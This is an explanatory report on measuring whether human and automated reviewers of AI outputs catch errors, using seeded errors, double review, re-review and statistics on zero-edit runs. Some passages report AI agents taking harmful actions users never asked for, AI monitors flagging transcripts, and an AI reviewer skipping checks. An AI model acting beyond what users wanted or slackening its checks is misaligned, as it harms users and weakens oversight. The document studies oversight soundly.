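A broken log is the easiest explanation to rule out. Someone can change a word in a test draft and check whether the log records the edit. It also matters whether the log contains 500 approvals or 500 empty fields, because a dashboard can show zero edits in both cases. *Missing data as data* makes this point with burglaries: if 99% of a city's residents answer and none reports one, burglary is probably rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

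Corrections made outside the log are nearly as easy to find. A support agent may approve a draft to close the task, then paste it into an email and fix it there. The log will show an unedited approval even though the customer received a corrected reply. Comparing the approved draft with the sent email in a few dozen cases would reveal this.

The date edits stopped also helps identify the cause. If everyone stopped on the same day, the likely cause is something that changed that day, such as the model, the review form or the logging software. A decline over several months is consistent with improving drafts or growing complacency. If cases are assigned at random and only one reviewer stopped editing, better drafts can't be the reason. With five reviewers each handling 100 outputs a week, a given reviewer who edits at the usual 5.9% would have a week without edits about once in 440 weeks.

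von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe a process at Duolingo that keeps the records needed for such comparisons. AI writes questions for the company's English test and people review them. For each reviewer, the company can count how many questions passed without editing, and it may flag someone who passes everything for more training. It also tracks how fast reviewers work and periodically gives them questions whose quality it already knows.

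Review times are most useful when they are impossibly short, as at Cigna. A manager can also check whether reviewers had enough time in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the time reviewers have. If 500 outputs each need a three-minute check, reviewers need 25 hours. If they had only ten, they can have properly checked at most 200 outputs. The paper cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

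Long review times are much weaker evidence of good review. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) examined how people review AI-made video ads, with and without a list of problems that AI judges had found. Even when reviewers without the list spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority verdict on the same ads. The gap may exaggerate what they missed, because some of the 65% is probably deference to the AI. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judges' findings about products, although only 46% of those findings agreed with labels that people had assigned blind.

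A record of which sources reviewers opened is better evidence than time spent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer instead of people. It checked financial briefs of nine figures each and could look up any line in the companies' official filings. Lijo put a wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. When told that only 3% had one, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, none did. Across the experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it. It had looked up no such line in any of the 16 reviews where it let a wrong figure through.

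Human reviewers are less consistent. As in the automation-bias experiments, they can have the right source open and still accept the machine's answer. So an unopened source is strong evidence that nobody checked the draft against it, but an opened one is only weak evidence that somebody did.

Some errors also get past people who are reading carefully. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers financial documents that had all been forged by using AI tools to replace the applicant's identity. The reviewers judged 115 of 132 "clear", and only 14 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that traced back to the forgery. They raised such a concern for 9 of the 23 documents in which an account number or other identifier was inconsistent, 5 of the 78 where finding the inconsistency required comparing two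 documents, and none of the 31 without an inconsistency.

Three reviewers are too few to estimate how well the profession does, and the paper's byline names a company, Scam.ai, alongside independent researchers. The study also did not record review times, so inattention may explain some of the misses. Still, the pattern suggests checking what kind of errors a second reader finds in approved outputs. Obvious errors, such as a wrong customer name, suggest that nobody looked. If only subtle errors remain, the reviewers may have looked but lacked the information or skill to see them.

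Attentive reviewers should also change hard cases more often than easy ones. A team that edits no password-reset replies but still edits disputed refunds is probably paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are clearly willing to object. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but concedes that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, and that plans leave more room for differences of taste. The 97% also excludes commands that no longer trigger a request, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking.

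The remaining possibility is that reviewers see errors but approve them anyway because correcting them is too much trouble. The extra report that VioGén requires may have this effect on Spanish police. An organisation can test for this by dropping the extra work for a random half of its cases for a few weeks. If edits reappear only in that half, the extra work was deterring reviewers from making them.

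### What 500 unedited outputs can prove

Suppose the log is sound and reviewers approved 500 outputs in a row without editing any. If their true edit rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no edits in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 500 outputs, the upper limit is about 0.6%.

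Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such a claim should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for complications. In a review process, the catch rate measures this. If reviewers make no needless edits, the edit rate is the AI error rate *e* times the catch rate *s*, so the upper limit on *e* is 0.6% divided by *s*.

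| Catch rate (*s*) | Upper limit on the AI error rate after 500 outputs with no edits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.75% |
| 33% | 1.8% |
| 13.6% | 4.4% |
| 0% | None |

Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught roughly a third of the errors, and paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a week with no edits is compatible with an average of 22 faulty outputs a week, and every faulty output in a week with no edits goes out.

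Epidemiologists make the same correction. The planners of *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, a survey of coronavirus infection in England, assumed that a self-administered swab would detect 65% of infections. They calculated that 476 tests in an area, all negative, would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. (Dividing 3/476 by 0.65 gives about 1.0%. Their higher figure is what a stricter, two-sided interval would give.)

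Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they have to show that a disease is absent from a country's herds. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Authorities instead choose a low prevalence that they would want to detect, and calculate how likely their testing would be to find at least one case if the disease were that common. A manager can do the same calculation for AI errors. If the AI error rate were 1%, reviewers with an 80% catch rate would make at least one correction in 500 outputs 98% of the time. Reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate would do so only 49% of the time, so their week without edits is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

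The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent and resemble future ones. If 400 of the 500 drafts come from one template, they are closer to one observation than to 400. The limit is an upper bound on the edit rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug-safety staff who use the rule to assign frequencies can make a side effect look more common than it is.

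### Counting the edits that should have happened

The rule of three requires a catch rate, which is uncertain when there are zero edits. Bayes' theorem can account for both explanations together. Suppose a manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that reviewers are not looking at all. If they are looking, they catch 80% of errors and make no needless edits. Blind re-review, or other evidence that doesn't depend on these reviewers, puts the AI error rate at 1%.

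Attentive reviewers would then change 0.8% of outputs, so the chance that they change none of 100 is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Out of 1,000 such teams, the 100 whose reviewers aren't looking all have zero edits, and so do about 403 of the 900 attentive teams. So about 20% of the 503 teams with zero edits aren't looking. After 500 outputs, only about 16 attentive teams would still have zero edits, and the share of zero-edit teams that aren't looking would rise to 86%.

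| AI error rate | Outputs with no edits | Edits expected from attentive reviewers | Chance that reviewers are not looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | – | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1% | 500 | 4 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 4 | 86% |

The third column determines the last one. Each expected edit that fails to appear multiplies the odds that nobody is reviewing the outputs by about 2.7. If those odds start at 1 to 9, a little over two missing edits make inattention as likely as not. Zero edits are more suspicious when more were expected, so 500 unedited outputs are alarming from a mediocre AI system but ordinary from an excellent one.

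Zero edits is stronger evidence of inattention when attentive reviewers also make needless edits. If they change 2% of sound outputs as well as the flawed ones, they should make almost three edits in 100 outputs. Zero edits in 100 then raises the chance of inattention to 65%, compared with 20% if attentive reviewers made no needless edits. When reviewers have strong opinions about wording, their needless edits make the edit rate hard to interpret, but the absence of those edits gives the team an early warning of inattention.

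The result also depends on the starting figure. A manager who starts with a 1% chance of inattention reaches only 36% after 500 clean outputs at a 1% error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against choosing a pessimistic starting figure just to be safe, because deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. It says analysts should use all the information they have, which here includes the workload, the review times and the same reviewers' past performance.

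### Unanimous witnesses

In the table above, confidence in the reviewers falls as approvals rise. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows that this happens whenever a hidden failure could make all the evidence agree regardless of the truth.

Their main example is a police line-up. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Before anyone testifies, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. This rises to a peak of about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, never reaching 95%, and then falls to below 60% after ten.

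Each honest witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty man only about half the time, so ten witnesses would very rarely all pick him. Ten witnesses at a biased line-up agree fairly often. Unanimity among ten therefore suggests that the line-up was biased, and a biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the man's guilt peaks when five witnesses agree, and ten in agreement are less convincing than three.

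Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient rule of Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin (23 judges in most capital cases) voted to condemn. Their model supports the rule, though they caution that real judges talk to one another and that the model's curves are unlikely to be exactly right. They also simplify by treating a line-up as either fair or badly biased. They advise setting an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that evidence can be rejected for being too consistent. In a review process, that would mean an alarm on long runs without edits.

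The same thing happens to a manager's opinion of the AI. Suppose the manager thinks error rates of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, and again starts with a 10% chance that reviewers aren't looking. As unedited outputs accumulate, the chance that the AI has the lower error rate rises from 50% to about 86% after 600 outputs, then falls to 54% after 5,000. By then, attentive reviewers should have made four edits even with the better AI, so the manager is 92% sure that reviewers aren't looking and has learned almost nothing about the AI.

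In this model, a long run of zeros means the approvals are no longer evidence that the AI is good, but it isn't evidence that the AI is bad, because the figure never falls below 50%. The figure can also settle above 50%. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the hidden failure is more common under one hypothesis, its presence is weak evidence for that hypothesis. Reviewers may well be more likely to stop reading when the drafts are good, in which case their inattention is weak evidence that the AI is good.

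A single reviewer is more vulnerable to this problem than a police line-up. A line-up with ten witnesses involves ten different people, and the police might run the procedure properly for some of them. If one reviewer has stopped reading, all 500 of their approvals share the same failure. Another 500 approvals from that reviewer would add no evidence, but 50 outputs checked by someone else might add some.

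### When zero is deserved

At an AI error rate of 0.1%, attentive reviewers who catch 80% of errors and make no needless edits will record zero edits in two weeks out of three. Such error rates are plausible for simple tasks and strong models. A manager who treats every week with zero edits as a failure will teach reviewers to change a few words in each batch.

A careful reviewer may make no edits because the drafts are accurate, as Lijo found with financial briefs written by a small AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5. A program that compared the model's figures with the filings found no errors in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, an AI reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter's record checked every line of 20 drafts and had nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having a larger model write the brief alone and took about three times as long, with no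 gain in accuracy. This was a small experiment by one researcher, and copying figures from a filing is easier to get right, and to check, than answering an angry customer.

Reviewers can also be right not to check. In Lijo's model, a person who knows the error rate and how much harm a missed error does stops checking once the errors found are no longer worth the time. But reviewers seldom know the error rate. The AI reviewer that relied on the false error rate of 3% followed the same logic and let wrong figures through in more than a fifth of the briefs.

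### Evidence for reviewing less

To justify reducing review, an organisation first has to decide how low an error rate would make review unnecessary. Suppose an error that reaches a customer takes ten hours of staff time to fix, and a three-minute check catches 80% of errors. Ignoring the time spent on corrections, each check saves an average of *e* × 0.8 × 600 minutes, where *e* is the AI's error rate. That is more than the three minutes the check takes if *e* is above about 0.63%.

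By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below that level takes about 480 audited outputs without an error. The outputs have to be a random sample of the same kind of case, and an auditor has to check each one against its sources. Ordinary approvals don't qualify. If the auditor misses one error in five, the number rises to 600, which would take 12 weeks with a weekly blind re-review of 50 outputs. If a perfect auditor finds one error, the number rises from 480 to about 760.

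*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* discusses a hospital that stops monitoring the hearts of low-risk patients and then sees no cardiac arrests among the next 100. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Staff will probably notice a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward, but errors in unreviewed replies may go unnoticed for months, so an organisation that cuts review should keep auditing a random sample. It should also restart the count when the model, its instructions or the mix of cases changes.

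An organisation might also reduce human review because the review doesn't work, which calls for different evidence. This is largely Anthropic's argument for having an automated check approve most of its coding agent's actions. The company claims that the check stops more of the agent's errors than users do. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is only moderate evidence, because Anthropic sells the product, an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. But it is the right kind of comparison, because it measures harm under both arrangements instead of counting approvals.

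AI companies have already gone much further in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's voluntary reporting that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This shows that companies are willing to rely on automated checks, but it isn't evidence that doing so is safe. Even if those 50 contained nothing wrong, they would reveal little about the transcripts the monitors didn't flag. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would be more informative.

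When an escaped error would be very serious, no realistic number of clean audits is enough to justify ending full review. If an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.006%, and showing that the AI is below it would take 48,000 clean audits, or almost two years of the running example's entire output. An organisation that can separate such cases from routine ones can keep full review for them and sample the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

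## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch errors?

An organisation needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it can decide whether to keep, cut or repair its review. It can measure this by putting known errors in the review queue, by having two people review the same outputs separately, or by having someone re-examine outputs that a reviewer approved. Known errors give the most precise estimate for the reviewing time they take, but only if they resemble real ones. The other two tests use real errors, but they miss any error that nobody recognises.

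### Seeded errors

A basic test with seeded errors has five steps:

1. Collect errors that the AI system has made before and put each one into an otherwise sound draft.
2. Have someone who knows the work confirm that each is a real error and that a reviewer could find it with the sources available.
3. Mix the altered drafts into the normal queue at random times, and keep a hidden list of them.
4. Block the release of every altered draft, whatever the reviewer decides.
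5. Check whether the reviewer removed the planted error or rejected the draft, and divide the number of catches by the number of seeds.

The last step requires reading the result, because a reviewer can edit a faulty draft and leave the error in, as happened with the physicians in section two.

An organisation can also use seeds to estimate the AI's error rate. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), trace this use to Harlan Mills, who proposed planting defects in software before testing it. Suppose that over ten weeks of the running example, reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeds and correct 200 real errors in 5,000 outputs. If they catch real errors at the same 80% rate, the AI made 250 errors, an error rate of 5%. If real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only half of them, the AI made 400, an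 error rate of 8%.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a large seeded test. The previous section's figures (97% of permission requests approved and 39% of plans rejected) are not catch rates, because nobody knows how many of the requests or plans were bad.

The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), regardless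 of session length.

With this many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the test resembles ordinary work. Testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to want people to score low and the check to score high, since it was about to make the check the default in its product.

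The drop from 17% to 5% looks like people losing attention, which the experiments in section two make plausible, but it could also come from differences between the early and late groups. The report doesn't say that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. People who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them. The design also can't separate individual differences from lapses, because each person saw only one dangerous command. A 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven, or that about one person in seven nearly always notices them. More training might help in the first case, and choosing different reviewers might help in the second.

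The comparison with the automated check leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the agent. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% in the later test. The difference could be chance, and the company may have changed the check in between. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed.

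The previous section's harm rates from real sessions (6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check) are hard to compare because they cover only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Suppose each arrangement had 1,000 sessions, 6 of them harmful. If the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, including all 6 harmful ones in each group, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common.

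The experiment is good evidence that people who approve many harmless requests in a row will usually approve a dangerous one too. It is weaker evidence of how often software engineers do so on their own projects, so an organisation that wants that figure would have to run the test on its own staff.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have run seeded tests on working staff for many years. The system, Threat Image Projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. QinetiQ, a supplier, says on its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the UK's regulated use of the system for more than 20 years. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when a work quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* discussed it for people monitoring radar screens.

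When an officer suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projected image. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for officers whose hit rate (the share of projected items they detect) falls below a threshold.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The target was to show a threat image in 2.9% of bags, and officers knew that the system was monitoring them.

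To find out how many images it takes to distinguish a good officer from a poor one, the researchers split each officer's results into two random halves and checked whether officers who did well on one half also did well on the other. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the officer. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last, which was more than most officers had seen in that period.

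The requirement grew because officers' scores bunched together near the top as the average hit rate approached and passed 90%, which made the officers harder to tell apart. Scores may have risen because the officers got better at their work or because they learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more when hit rates approach 90%, starting with the images that nearly everyone detects.

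To check whether the scores reflected real detection, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in an officer's hit rate was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers found only 79% of the items in covert tests, less than their hit rate on projected images. The scores were therefore useful for comparing officers but overstated how many real threats they would find. One likely reason is that some projected images look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers at an international airport considered about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine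 the system.

The immediate feedback can mislead officers. If almost every threat they see is a projection, they may conclude that a bag is safe once the system reports that no projection is present. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests with real objects. Similarly, if reviewers of AI drafts got a congratulatory message for each seed they caught, they might flag a real error, get no message and think they were wrong. Telling them the results at the end of the month avoids this.

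### How many seeds, and how often

At a catch rate of about 80%, 50 seeds give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Halving that margin takes four times as many seeds. Fifty seeds are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but not from one of 75%. They are also too few to judge individuals, because if five reviewers see ten seeds each, the margin for each person is about 25 points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, and using a large, representative set of threat images.

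An organisation could reach 50 seeds in about three months by adding four a week to the 500 outputs in the running example. If each seed takes three minutes to review, the test uses two and a half hours of reviewers' time, plus the time needed to write and check the seeds.

A common objection, raised in section two, is that seeded errors inflate the catch rate by making errors more common. How much this matters depends on how rare real errors are.

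| AI error rate | Real faulty outputs a week | With four seeds added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 29 | 16% |
| 1% | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 800% |

If real errors are rare, planting errors in the review queue could make the measured catch rate much higher than it was before the test. At a real error rate of 0.1%, nearly every error reviewers saw would be planted, whereas at 5% they would hardly notice the increase in errors.

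The objection applies most strongly to a short test that the organisation uses to describe normal work. If seeding is permanent, reviewers always work under test conditions, and any extra alertness is a benefit, as it is meant to be at airports. An organisation can also check for the effect directly by re-reviewing samples of outputs approved in the weeks before and after seeding began.

### Making seeds realistic

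Planted errors are often too easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite other software researchers who hold that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had the same problem when planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the AI systems found nearly everything. Litvak made the test harder by also deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30.

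A seeded error can also be invalid. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos and showed the system's scores to 12 experienced teachers. The researchers later discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. If they had kept those 8, nearly a quarter of the test would have penalised people for missing changes that might not have been errors.

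The mix of error types in a test matters as much as their difficulty. For example, reviewers of clinic notes might catch 95% of wrong dates and 30% of missing allergy warnings. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 63%. But if missing warnings made up nine in ten real errors, the true rate would be about 37%. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and says nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

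One remedy is to calculate a catch rate for each type of error and use it to scale up the number of real errors found. If reviewers catch 10% of seeded omissions, the real total is about ten times the number of real omissions they find. Litvak considers a version of this and points out that it doesn't work for types of error that no reviewer ever catches, because there is no count to scale up.

The queue should also contain some drafts that an expert has confirmed to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The airport data couldn't be used to measure false alarms, because the system couldn't separate them from bags that officers had rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. Dong and colleagues could measure false alarms because they compared the altered scores with 80 scores that they judged to be about right.

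### Keeping seeds out of release, and telling staff

If a seeded error reaches a customer, the organisation has deliberately caused a real error, so the safest design keeps the altered version out of the live process. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text on the tester's screen, so approving the dangerous command could not run it. For customer replies, the review tool could show an altered copy and hold the original draft. Once the reviewer has decided, the original goes to a colleague for ordinary review. This requires a second review and adds a short delay, so urgent cases shouldn't include seeded errors. Before starting, someone should approve a harmless seeded error as a test and confirm that nothing is sent.

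An organisation can reasonably tell staff that seeds exist without telling them when or where. The airport officers knew about the projected images, and their scores still predicted their performance in covert tests. Dong and colleagues told their experts only that the AI could be wrong, which is practical for a one-off study. In a permanent programme, reviewers would eventually discover undisclosed seeds and might reasonably feel that their employer had tricked them. Announcing the seeds may itself make people more careful, which is another reason not to treat the first month's result as normal.

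A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* suggests that companies share test results anonymously with the whole team and study why reviewers missed errors. This approach suits a small test, which can show that the team overlooks omitted warnings but not who is worst at spotting them.

### Two independent reviews

Two people can compare the errors each of them found to estimate how many they both missed. They review the same original AI drafts without seeing each other's edits. Someone then decides which changes corrected real errors.

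Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20 errors, which suggests that B catches 60% of errors. If B's 15 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 25:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Suppose reviewers A and B check the same work. A finds 20 errors and B finds 15, including 12 that A also found. A therefore caught 12 of B's 15 errors, a catch rate of 80%. If A's 20 errors are about 80% of the total, there are about 25 errors. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so an estimated two escaped both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch one day and count how many marked ones they catch on another.

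The estimate assumes that an error A misses is no harder for B to find than one A catches, but some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the drafts also lacked ten warnings that neither reviewer knew to look for. The true total would be 35, but the reviewers' lists would not change, and the formula would still give 25. A's real catch rate would be 57%, not the estimated 80%.

Anthropic's experiment provides a known total for checking the formula, with the tester and the automated check as the two reviewers. The report includes enough figures to complete the table.

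| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. The testers and the check together caught 943, leaving an estimated 35 that escaped both, but the actual number was 110. The check blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused but only 88% of those they approved, probably because some commands were more obviously dangerous than others. This modest overlap in what people and software found difficult caused the estimate to leave out about two-thirds of the commands that both missed.

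Briand and colleagues found the same bias when they tested such formulas on software requirements documents with known defects. Professionals at NASA had inspected the documents separately. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. Methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find did better, with typical errors of 5% to 16% for four or five inspectors. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes similar underestimates in public health and demography, where people who appear on one list are often more likely to appear on another.

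False corrections raise the estimate instead. If 5 of A's 20 "errors" were matters of taste that B ignored, counting them would raise the estimated total from about 19 to 25. The test also needs many outputs when errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, both people would have to review all 500 outputs from one week to find 25 errors.

AI reviewers could make double review cheaper, but they also miss some of the same errors as one another. In Litvak's test, combining every system's findings raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no further errors. An organisation should therefore choose a second reviewer who works differently from the first, and treat the estimated total number of errors as a minimum.

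### Re-reviewing what reviewers approved

The remaining test is the blind re-review from section four, using a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved unchanged. It can give an early warning, and it can also give the catch rate if the organisation counts the real corrections that reviewers made.

Over ten weeks of the running example, reviewers correct 200 real errors and approve about 4,700 outputs unchanged. A second reader checks 500 of the approved outputs and finds 5 errors, or 1%. At that rate, reviewers missed about 47 errors, so their catch rate is 200 / (200 + 47), or 81%. Because the second reader found only 5 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 93%. The checks take 25 hours at three minutes each. Fifty seeded errors would give a narrower range in a tenth of the reviewing time, but the errors the second reader finds are real.

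The rate of errors among approved outputs (the escape rate) can't replace the catch rate. An escape rate of 1% means that reviewers catch 80% of errors if the AI error rate is 5%, but only 20% if it is 1.25%.

Lawyers have argued for years about a similar test, called the elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks them, and people read only the highest-ranked ones. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* defines the elusion test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample shows roughly how many the search missed.

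If the test samples only unread documents, it misses the relevant ones that reviewers read and discarded. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Read and marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Relevant in a random sample | 450 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 40 of 2,000 |
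| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

In one deliberately extreme example, lawyers who sample only the unread documents and trust every decision the reviewers made appear to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. If they also sample the documents reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant, the estimate falls to 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. The example's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter testing, but courts in the Uber sexual-assault and insulin-pricing cases have required samples from all three groups.

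A real comparison in 2026 had a similar result. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how the law firm Redgrave had 45,004 documents reviewed twice, once by a generative AI tool and once by a team of 24 people working with ranking software. According to ACEDS, an elusion test, which samples the documents the software has discarded, found nothing relevant, so the software reported that the human review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert then checked a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier verdicts, and estimated that the human review had found 64%. The AI tool found 88%. The elusion test had missed the documents that people had read and wrongly marked irrelevant.

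Relativity, which sells both tools, reports that the elusion rate was 3% for the human team and 1% for the AI tool. Because relevant documents were rare, the human team's 3% rate meant it had missed more than a third of them. In its user instructions, *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, Relativity recommends sampling all documents and says that near the end of a review this takes about as much work as sampling only the unread ones.

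For AI drafts, the corresponding groups are drafts that reviewers changed, drafts they approved, and any sent out without human review. Sampling from all three also helps keep the re-review blind. ACEDS warns of bias when second readers know that every document they see was previously judged irrelevant. Second readers who see only approved drafts can likewise guess that a colleague found nothing wrong. Including the original versions of drafts that reviewers changed removes that clue and shows how many of the changes were unnecessary.

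The second reader should also have more time, better sources or more expertise than the first. In the example above, a second reader who found only half of the remaining errors would estimate the catch rate at 89% when it was about 80%.

### Reviewing fewer, riskier items

An organisation with a low catch rate can keep human review but have reviewers spend the same total time on fewer outputs. Telling them to try harder is unlikely to fix the problem. Suppose reviewers in the running example spend three minutes on each of 500 outputs a week and catch 40% of errors, or 10 of 25. The organisation could instead pick the 150 riskiest outputs, such as large refunds and unfamiliar types of case, and allow ten minutes for each. If those 150 contain 20 of the 25 errors and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%, reviewers would catch 16 errors a week instead of 10. The share of reviewed outputs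 with errors would also rise from 5% to 13%, which should help reviewers stay alert.

This works only if the organisation can tell which outputs are risky. 150 outputs chosen at random would contain seven or eight errors, and reviewers would catch about six, fewer than before. Either way, the other 350 outputs would go out unread, so someone should keep checking a random sample of them.

### An automated check before the human one

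Software can check every output and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check did much better than the testers, and combining the two would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

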